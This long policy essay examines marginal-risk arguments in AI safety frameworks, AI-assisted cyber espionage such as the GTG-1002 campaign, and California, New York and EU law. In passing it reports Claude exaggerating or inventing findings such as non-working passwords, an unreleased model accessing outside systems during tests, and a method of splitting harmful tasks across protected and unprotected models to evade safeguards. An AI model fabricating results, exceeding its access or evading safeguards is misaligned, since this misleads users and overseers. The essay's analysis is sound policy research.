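Threat-intelligence reports provide limited evidence because a company can watch an account until banning it, but usually can't see what the user does next. Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts didn't follow the users to other services. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found that some of the groups the company had banned were using several AI models, in one case apparently asking ChatGPT to write prompts for a different video generator. These groups evidently knew about the alternatives and could use them. But they were also combining models, and the companies' argument rests on the assumption that attackers gain nothing from doing so.

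The forum study by Hughes and colleagues suggests that many criminals don't look for the least protected model, since users took up Claude and found uncensored models slower and less useful. A model without safeguards can fully substitute for a safeguarded one only if it works as well.

Criminologists have studied a similar question for much longer, because protecting one target may simply send offenders to another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures against crime, such as cameras and better lighting. Displacement, such as more crime in neighbouring streets, appeared in 26% of the 574 observations where it could have shown up. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the protected target. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected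 target.

Car theft is a less reassuring case. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes how Britain required the locks only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. West Germany had required them on all cars, new and old, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell. One company's safeguard resembles the British rule, while the German rule is more like an industry-wide standard.

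A closer parallel to AI is the market for "booters", websites that knock other websites offline for a small fee. The FBI shut down a group of them in December 2018. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found in *Booting the Booters* that attacks worldwide fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, even though other booters were still open. Some customers evidently took a while to find a new supplier or never found one.

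Switching chatbots is probably easier than any of this. A user refused by one model can paste the same request into another within a minute. So displacement may well be higher for AI than for street crime, but these studies don't justify assuming it is complete.

A company's safeguards keep some of their value if not every attacker switches to a competitor's unprotected model. Suppose 1,000 attackers succeed 1% of the time with the company's protected model and 2% of the time with any unprotected one. Of these, 700 know about the competitor's model and can use it. They succeed 14 times, and the other 300 succeed 3 times with the protected model, for a total of 17. If the company removes its safeguards, the 300 also succeed 2% of the time and the total rises to 20. The safeguards were preventing three attacks, compared with the ten they would have prevented without the competitor.

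Now suppose the two models have different strengths, and using them together raises the success rate to 2.3% for the 700 who can use both. The total rises to 22.1 attacks, so removing the safeguards has caused 5.1 extra attacks instead of 3. This can happen even if the models have equal average scores, since one may be better at writing code and the other at planning. A 2024 paper by Erik Jones and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, showed how an attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable, protected model and the harmful parts to a weaker model without safeguards.

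### Checking a competitor's model

Before a company can use a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own, it has to find out whether the competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. It may not even be sure how capable its own model is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, the company may have to rely on published results, which can exaggerate performance or come from tests that aren't comparable.

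Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and an outsider who tests a finished model can't see everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also reach similar levels of protection by different methods. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models.

A company's mistakes in comparing itself with a competitor are likely to favour lower safeguards. Under commercial pressure, the company has reason to overestimate the competitor's capabilities and underestimate the competitor's safeguards, since both errors make its own safeguards seem pointless. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks don't explain how companies would make these comparisons or deal with the difficulties.

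The frameworks are just as vague about how much additional risk is too much. Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" increase and OpenAI's refers to a "meaningful" one, without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated limit, an outsider can't easily tell when a company has weakened its standards.

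### Two models that each add nothing

Marginal risk assessments can miss harm even when companies have perfect information. Suppose two companies offer interchangeable models, and criminals can cause 10 units of harm with either one. Adding one model when the other is already available causes no further harm. Each company can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of 0, even though none of the harm would occur without the two models.

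Under Meta's 2025 rule, neither model would count as critical, because the harm could still occur if either one were unavailable. Courts have faced a similar problem when several companies contribute to the same injury.

The Shapley value, which Murray and colleagues used to divide an increase in cyber damage among its causes, can also divide this harm between the companies. Each model's share is the harm it adds when the models are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

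| Order of arrival | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The two shares add up to the actual total, as the figures in an environmental inventory must. But no decision open to either company would change the harm by 5. If one company withdraws its model, the harm stays at 10, and if both do, it falls to 0. If a third interchangeable model appears, each company's share drops to 3.3 even though the harm is unchanged, so a company that judged its performance by its share would have a perverse incentive to welcome careless competitors.

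The forum post that compared AI developers to badly secured virus laboratories argued that one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, because there are about three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts. If the total risk is a large chance of human extinction, dividing it by ten would hardly make it acceptable.

The example of three developers with an 80% chance each was a commenter's reply to this claim. In the full version, 80% is each developer's chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Whichever developer gets there first decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its system is hostile enough to do it. The risk of extinction is then

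(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%.

With only two developers, it would be (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%, so the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total rather than a third.

The post's author accepted the point and added a correction. When risks are this high, the catastrophe would probably happen anyway, so stopping one developer changes little. The claim holds up better when risks are low. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and each developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. The author also noted that developers use similar technology and so may fail for the same reasons, which lowers each one's marginal risk further. But more developers also means more competition, which might encourage all of them to take bigger risks.

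The Shapley value helps explain the disagreement. In the commenter's example, the first developer to arrive adds 72 percentage points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. Each developer's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all orders of arrival, which is 29.76 points, or a third of the total. The post's original estimate was therefore correct as an attributional share, but not as an estimate of how much the risk would fall if one developer stopped.

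### Ten increases of 5%

Small increases can also accumulate. If a company or its competitors raise the risk by 5% ten times in a row, the total increase is 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or 63%. A company that treats any increase above 5% as meaningful would never reach that threshold if it compared each step with the risk just before it. If it used a fixed starting point instead, the second step would exceed the threshold, because the total increase would be 10.25%.

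Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It can arise even if every company is right that its own contribution is small. A regulator or another body that tracked the total could notice the rise, but a company that looks only at its latest change will not.

The forum post adds that a company can make almost any increase look marginal by splitting it into smaller steps. A limit on the rate of increase would prevent this better than a limit on each step, but it would also have to account for the number of companies. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month, the risk more than triples in a year.

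### The least careful developer

If companies measure their safeguards against a competitor's, the least careful developer in effect sets the standard for everyone. One company's decision to cut its protection could lead several others to do the same within weeks. Stelling and colleagues also raise the concern that companies could weaken standards collectively. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after its publication.

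OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent such a race to the bottom, and it would partly do so. Suppose five companies each stop 90% of the attackers who use their models, and one of them then drops to 50%. If the other four may not go lower than the weakest company, none of them will fall below 50%. Without that condition, one company might drop to 45% in response, another to 40%, and so on. Anthropic's old clause set no such limit.

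The promise still allows a large fall in protection. The four careful companies could all cut theirs to 51% and remain more protective than the fifth. If attackers are spread evenly across the five models and never switch, the share who get through would rise from 18% to about 49%.

OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, should rule this out, because its safeguards still stop attackers who never switch. The promise to stay more protective is therefore most useful if OpenAI misjudges the effect on risk. At 51%, it would provide little protection. A requirement to stay well above the other developer, or above a fixed minimum, would provide more.

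Relative standards can also raise safety. Under a European transport principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the minimum rises as technology improves. A competitor clause lets the minimum fall because it compares a model with a less safe alternative. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies take open models into account when deciding how well to secure a model against theft, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

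### Anthropic's new starting point

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The competitor clause was an exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, reverses this arrangement. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

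The change applies to the stronger safeguards Anthropic expected to need later, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. It did not weaken any safeguards already in place. The stronger ones are now recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful companies could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

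The policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
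| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay in the table applies if just one competitor is close behind and can't show that its model is safe. One careless developer can therefore free Anthropic from the obligation, as it could under the old clause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't promise to.

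The change also affects what happens when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. Anthropic's stronger safeguards would have stayed in place under the old policy unless it decided that the exception applied, whereas under the new one it has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Because that evidence is so hard to get, the new default could make a considerable difference.

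The question may already be pressing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had probably not met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers models it will "imminently develop", so it could take effect before a finished model meets the threshold. But Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

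In other respects the new policy is stricter about marginal reasoning. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports that assess the risk remaining after its safeguards, and must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it decides that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this marginal argument is a major part of the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve the report.

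These rules make a gradual rise in total risk easier to notice, though they don't require Anthropic to stop it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the policy blocks an unsafe release, and that Anthropic has told everyone it will keep up with competitors even if that means releasing unsafe models.

Williams and Freund had a similar first reaction but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, since the old exception allowed it to avoid doing so. Using that exception would also have given the company a reason to understate its marginal risk. They would rather Anthropic state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing comparable reports.

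### What a six-week delay changes

When a company becomes more careful, the effects on other companies also matter. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop the next one. He proposed that the law require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

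The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but not nearly enough. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

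The figure of two to three days is a consequential estimate, but it covers only the direct effect on the pace of development, and Amodei's case for careful behaviour depends mostly on indirect effects. He argues that responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

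Even a small chance of influencing others could outweigh the direct effect. Suppose the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days, and there is a 10% chance that Anthropic's example leads to a law requiring the 60-day wait. If the law delayed these capabilities by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate for superintelligence, the average delay would rise by 12.6 days to 15.1. The median would still be 2.5 days, because there is a 90% chance that no such law results. A median can therefore omit most of the expected benefit even if the forecasters include influence on others in their model.

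However, a competitor might use the six weeks to speed up its own work by winning customers, raising money and hiring researchers. If Anthropic lost its place among the leading companies, its example would probably influence others less. Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Lifland's recommendation also depends on influence. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, a unilateral delay would be valuable mainly for the agreements it makes possible, which counting the days of delay at one company leaves out.

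Nobody has measured these indirect effects. Amodei's evidence is his own account of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The timing of other companies' decisions isn't conclusive either. eWeek reported that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. If OpenAI slows down again in 2027, Anthropic's example will be only one of several possible reasons.

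## AI-run espionage: share of the work and effect on the harm

Much of the public evidence about how real attackers use AI comes from threat reports by the companies that make the models. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Readers can easily mistake that figure for the share of the harm that Claude caused.

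The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

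People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The attackers also had to check Claude's results because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

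### Could outsiders check the report?

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this, such as the addresses of the computers the attackers used. Other organisations can use them to check whether the same attackers targeted them, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Anthropic published none, and CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised it for this and described the techniques as off-the-shelf. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, several independent experts doubted that the attacks were as autonomous as Anthropic said.

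The point about off-the-shelf techniques does little to weaken Anthropic's account, because the company wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because other organisations might have used them to confirm the campaign or discover more victims. But even good indicators would not have confirmed the 80–90% figure, since traces in a victim's network rarely show how much of the work a model did, and checking that would require Anthropic's own logs.

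Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests. Its announcement first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for people typing commands, so it supports the claim of heavy automation, but it isn't enough to calculate what percentage of the work was automated.

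Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators of compromise for several groups. Microsoft had already described a method that one of these groups used to steal data through hotel Wi-Fi. These details make the attacks easier to verify, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic's account of how much Claude contributed.

### Steps, hours and decisions

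A share of the work is an attributional figure. It divides the work done in an actual campaign between the model and the people, so the shares sum to 100%. As with the emissions of the Swedish heat-and-power plant, the result depends on the unit used to divide the total. Anthropic doesn't specify a unit for its 80–90% figure. Its full report applies the figure to "tactical work", while its announcement applies it to the whole campaign, which also includes choosing targets and building the attack software.

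Two worked examples in the full report show how much the choice of unit matters. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes.

| Unit | Claude's share when exploiting a weakness | Claude's share when extracting a database |
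|---|---|---|
| Steps listed | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Time | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Approvals | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Counting steps gives the share closest to Anthropic's estimate, but the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the work. In the first example, Anthropic groups Claude's 14 steps into five tasks, and counting those tasks against the operator's two steps would reduce Claude's share to 71%. Counting only approvals reduces it to zero, although Claude made many smaller decisions, such as what to examine next.

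The time figures leave out the hours people spent building the software that directed Claude. Suppose that work took 300 hours, or ten hours for each of the 30 targets. If Claude then worked for four hours per target and an operator for ten minutes, Claude's share of the time would be 28%, compared with 96% if the building time were left out.

Even a single action can be hard to assign to either the human or the AI. Guru and colleagues describe the final download of stolen data as directed by a human, although the attackers carried it out through tools connected to Claude. The download is Claude's work if work is measured in commands, but human work if it is measured in decisions.

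None of these figures is a share of the harm. In its 2026 report, Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" because a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

### The campaign without Claude

Suppose the "handful" was five intrusions and Claude did 85% of the work. Its effect on the harm would still depend on what the group would have done without it. If the group would have carried out the same five by hand, Claude added none. If it had only enough staff to attack six of the 30 organisations, and one attack in six succeeded, it would have managed one intrusion, and Claude added four. Claude could also have reduced the harm, because using it exposed the group's work to Anthropic, which warned the victims, whereas a slower campaign by hand might have gone unnoticed for longer.

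To choose between these possibilities, an analyst would need to know:

- how often the group attacked and succeeded before it used Claude, and whether that rate was already changing;
- how many staff Claude freed, and what they did instead;
- which tools or models the group would otherwise have used, and how well they would have worked;
- what the group did after Anthropic closed its accounts.

Anthropic's report answers none of these questions. The company says AI agents can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. If the group moved any hackers Claude replaced to other targets, Claude also contributed to intrusions that don't appear in its logs, but not if the group just saved their wages. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams, whose later work could be a further consequence of the campaign.

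OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a different case, which gives rare evidence of substitution. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert propaganda operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI saw signs that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The refusal apparently didn't prevent the operation, though it may have delayed or weakened it.

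Closing an account doesn't necessarily end an attacker's access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a political activist who used Claude for a month only through stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Neither case shows what GTG-1002 did, but an estimate that assumes a ban ends all use of a model will overstate the ban's effect.

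### New abilities or only speed?

Many threat reports include a judgement about whether AI has given attackers new abilities or just made them faster. This judgement is closer to consequential accounting than AI's share of the work is, because it compares attackers with a baseline, but the baseline is often unstated.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. Michael Flossman, the head of OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a shift from productivity gains to novel malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running.

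The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was more cautious. Google had seen productivity gains, but no government-backed group or propaganda operation with "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In the May edition, Google reported the first attack code that it believed criminals had developed with AI to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google may have discovered the code before the criminals could use it. Another group had sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them, and Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

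By November 2026, Google had announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, added that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they imply different baselines.

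| Source and date | Judgement | Baseline it implies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No novel offensive capabilities | Methods that attackers in general already used |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Novel AI-enabled malware | Earlier malware and attackers' earlier uses of AI |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Productivity gains, no breakthrough | The existing threat landscape, including earlier uses of AI |
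| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Some work impractical without AI | The same attackers without AI |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Familiar techniques, much less labour | The same attackers without AI, and the staff such attacks needed a year earlier |
| Google, quoted by Matthews, November 2026 | Known flaws, greater speed and scale | Attackers' earlier methods and pace |

Of these sources, Anthropic's 2026 report comes closest to stating its baseline. It defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of their work. But Anthropic had no comparison group, so its conclusions are investigators' judgements about what the attackers could have done without AI.

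Whether an ability is new also depends on whose abilities the analyst considers. Anthropic says that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Yet the activist with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. In several attacks, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the WordPress website software, using code developed with Claude. Security experts would recognise this type of attack, but the activist may not have been able to carry it out before. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar judgement from Google in September. Harm can rise a great deal without any new technique if many more people can do what only governments could do before.

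Speed alone can also cause attacks that would not otherwise happen. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of earning a criminal $100,000, so it brings in $5,000 on average. The attack isn't worth attempting if the labour costs $8,000, but it becomes worthwhile if AI cuts that to $1,000. Every such attack is a consequence of AI, even if the technique is 20 years old. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to lead to additional attacks on targets that used to be barely worthwhile.

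Speed can raise the success rate too. One system that Google found in November examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. If a company takes five days to install an update, an attacker who needs ten days to exploit the flaw will fail, but one who needs a single day can succeed. Google didn't disclose how many of the system's attacks succeeded, so the size of the effect is unknown.

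### Counting incidents "involving AI"

A confirmed incident shows that someone has used AI in a certain way outside a test, and the count of confirmed incidents is a minimum for the true number. Even a few cases can show that a method has spread. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that attackers of every type it had investigated, from government agencies to lone individuals, now used GTG-1002's method. But the company had selected its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common the method is.

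A rising count of AI-related attacks is weak evidence of rising harm. If there are 1,000 attacks every year and the share involving AI grows from 10% to 80%, the count rises from 100 to 800, although the total hasn't changed. Better detection can also raise the count without any increase in attacks. The count can fall because attackers have switched to models they run themselves, where no company can see them.

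AI's contribution varies widely among operations described as "involving AI". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with some help from ChatGPT. Much of what it published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. A simple count of operations involving AI would give this one the same weight as GTG-1002's campaign.

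The effects of incidents vary just as much. OpenAI found that some posts from one batch of AI-generated propaganda got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that neither of two Chinese operations appeared to attract much genuine engagement.

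The count here also depends on the unit chosen. GTG-1002's campaign could count as one incident, about 30 attempts or a handful of intrusions. One ShinyHunters member broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, which could count as one incident or about 200. If an operation uses models from several companies, each company may report it separately.

Counting an attacker's techniques doesn't solve the problem. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques in the standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They concluded that the group stood out for how it linked the techniques.

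To learn more from a trend in AI-related attacks, researchers would need a fixed definition of those attacks, a stable rate of detection, and a count of attacks that didn't involve AI. If AI-related attacks rise from 100 to 800 while other attacks fall from 900 to 200, attackers have probably just changed their tools. If other attacks instead stay at 900, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,700, which suggests that AI has added attacks. Even then, some or all of the increase might have happened without AI, for example because more criminals took up hacking or more companies put vulnerable systems online.

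## California's frontier AI law and liability for harm with several causes

A developer whose model helped an attacker can argue that the attacker would have managed without it, by using a search engine or another company's model. Legislators and courts must decide how much weight to give this argument. California's frontier AI law allows it for information that people can find without a general-purpose AI model, but not for information that only other such models provide. Courts in compensation cases dealt with similar arguments about fires, dust and medicines long before AI.

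### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model "will materially contribute to" a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

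- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets a narrow system boundary for cyberattacks. If a hacker uses a model to cause $2 billion of damage but supervises the attack throughout, the harm probably falls outside it. Even a much more destructive version of GTG-1002's espionage campaign might not have qualified, because people approved the main steps.

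The definition also excludes information that a model provides if the public can get it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any AI model, whatever its size, that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer can therefore use the exclusion if a public website gives the same answers, but not just because an open-weight chatbot does.

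The exclusion depends on whether the information is available, not on what attackers would have done. In the invented example of 1,000 attacks, the effect of a release depended on the share of attackers who would otherwise have used an existing model. SB 53 does not require an estimate of that share. Where information is concerned, it in effect assumes that every attacker could switch to a public website and none could switch to another chatbot. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but applying them is much easier than estimating criminals' behaviour.

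The result is close to a pre-AI baseline, but the law sets no baseline year, so the baseline includes whatever people have published by the time of the assessment. A specialised AI program that only predicts protein shapes is not a foundation model, so its published results could count as another source. Chatbot text that someone posted online may also count, since a website is literally a source other than a foundation model. On that reading, the baseline would gradually come to include the output of AI models.

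The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent's actions, even if the agent follows a published method. It also may not apply when a model combines hints from 40 scientific papers into one working procedure, because the facts were already public but arguably not in a substantially similar form. The law doesn't specify how similar the form has to be. Legislators added the exclusion by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

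### Contribution without a baseline

SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", but in ordinary language a model can contribute to a disaster that would have happened anyway. Suppose terrorists follow a model's instructions for making a chemical weapon, and another chatbot would have given them the same instructions. The model contributed materially, although its marginal risk compared with the other chatbot was zero. But the exclusion applies if a public manual contains substantially the same instructions, even if the terrorists had never heard of the manual.

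SB 53's definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model didn't materially contribute. Harm can therefore still fall under the definition when the attacker also needed hacking tools.

These tests affect what developers must investigate and report, not who compensates victims. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, but a company that compares its model only with competitors' models could miss a risk the legal definition covers.

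For information covered by SB 53, the control group that best matches the law has access to the public internet but no chatbots, as in the biology trials. A control group using last year's model would measure improvement over a source that doesn't count as an alternative under the law.

### New York's change of wording

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition and exclusions. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

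An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted harm inflicted by another person against the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The bill didn't specify a baseline for this comparison, so a developer could have argued that its model made nothing easier because criminals already had an equally good one.

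Whether a release was legal could have depended on the answer, because this version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The current definition removes most of the ambiguity about information, since other foundation models no longer count as alternative sources, but people could still disagree about what "materially" means.

### Comparisons in the EU Code of Practice

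The EU regulates advanced models through its AI Act, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A company therefore can't avoid the rules just because a competitor already offers an equally capable model.

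The Code requires companies to always assess certain risks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This covers help for human hackers, which California's definition mostly leaves out. But the Code sets no baseline for measuring whether barriers are lower.

Elsewhere, the Code allows or requires comparisons with particular models.

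| Purpose | Model used for comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model against theft | A more capable model that anyone can download | The developer is exempt from the security commitment |
| Identifying "similarly safe or safer" models | A reference model that the developer knows well and has no reason to consider unacceptably risky | Less outside testing and reporting |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Other models on the market, as background information | Not specified |

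The exemption for theft makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It applies only if the developer's model is inferior, so a model that equals the best open one still needs protection. A closed competitor's poor security doesn't affect whether the exemption applies. The Code doesn't explain how to rank models with different strengths, which could matter for models as closely matched as gpt-oss and its open rivals.

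The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models is stricter. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, which the Code assumes is true of the developer's own models. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it or publish a summary of its risk report.

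A careless competitor's model will rarely qualify as a reference, because the developer would know too little about it and might have reason to think its risks unacceptable. By contrast, the company clauses that allow weaker safeguards apply when a competitor has been careless. The Code's rule could still permit a slow rise in risk if each model is slightly riskier than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next. But every new model also needs a full assessment showing that its own risks are acceptable, which should eventually stop the rise.

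Under the Code, developers must set risk levels based mainly on a model's capabilities, and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The information they must consider can include an analysis of what other models on the market can do. But the Code leaves open the most important question, which is whether a dangerous capability becomes more acceptable when competitors already offer it. Williams and colleagues therefore had good reason to find the rules on misuse safeguards ambiguous.

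### When the harm would have happened anyway

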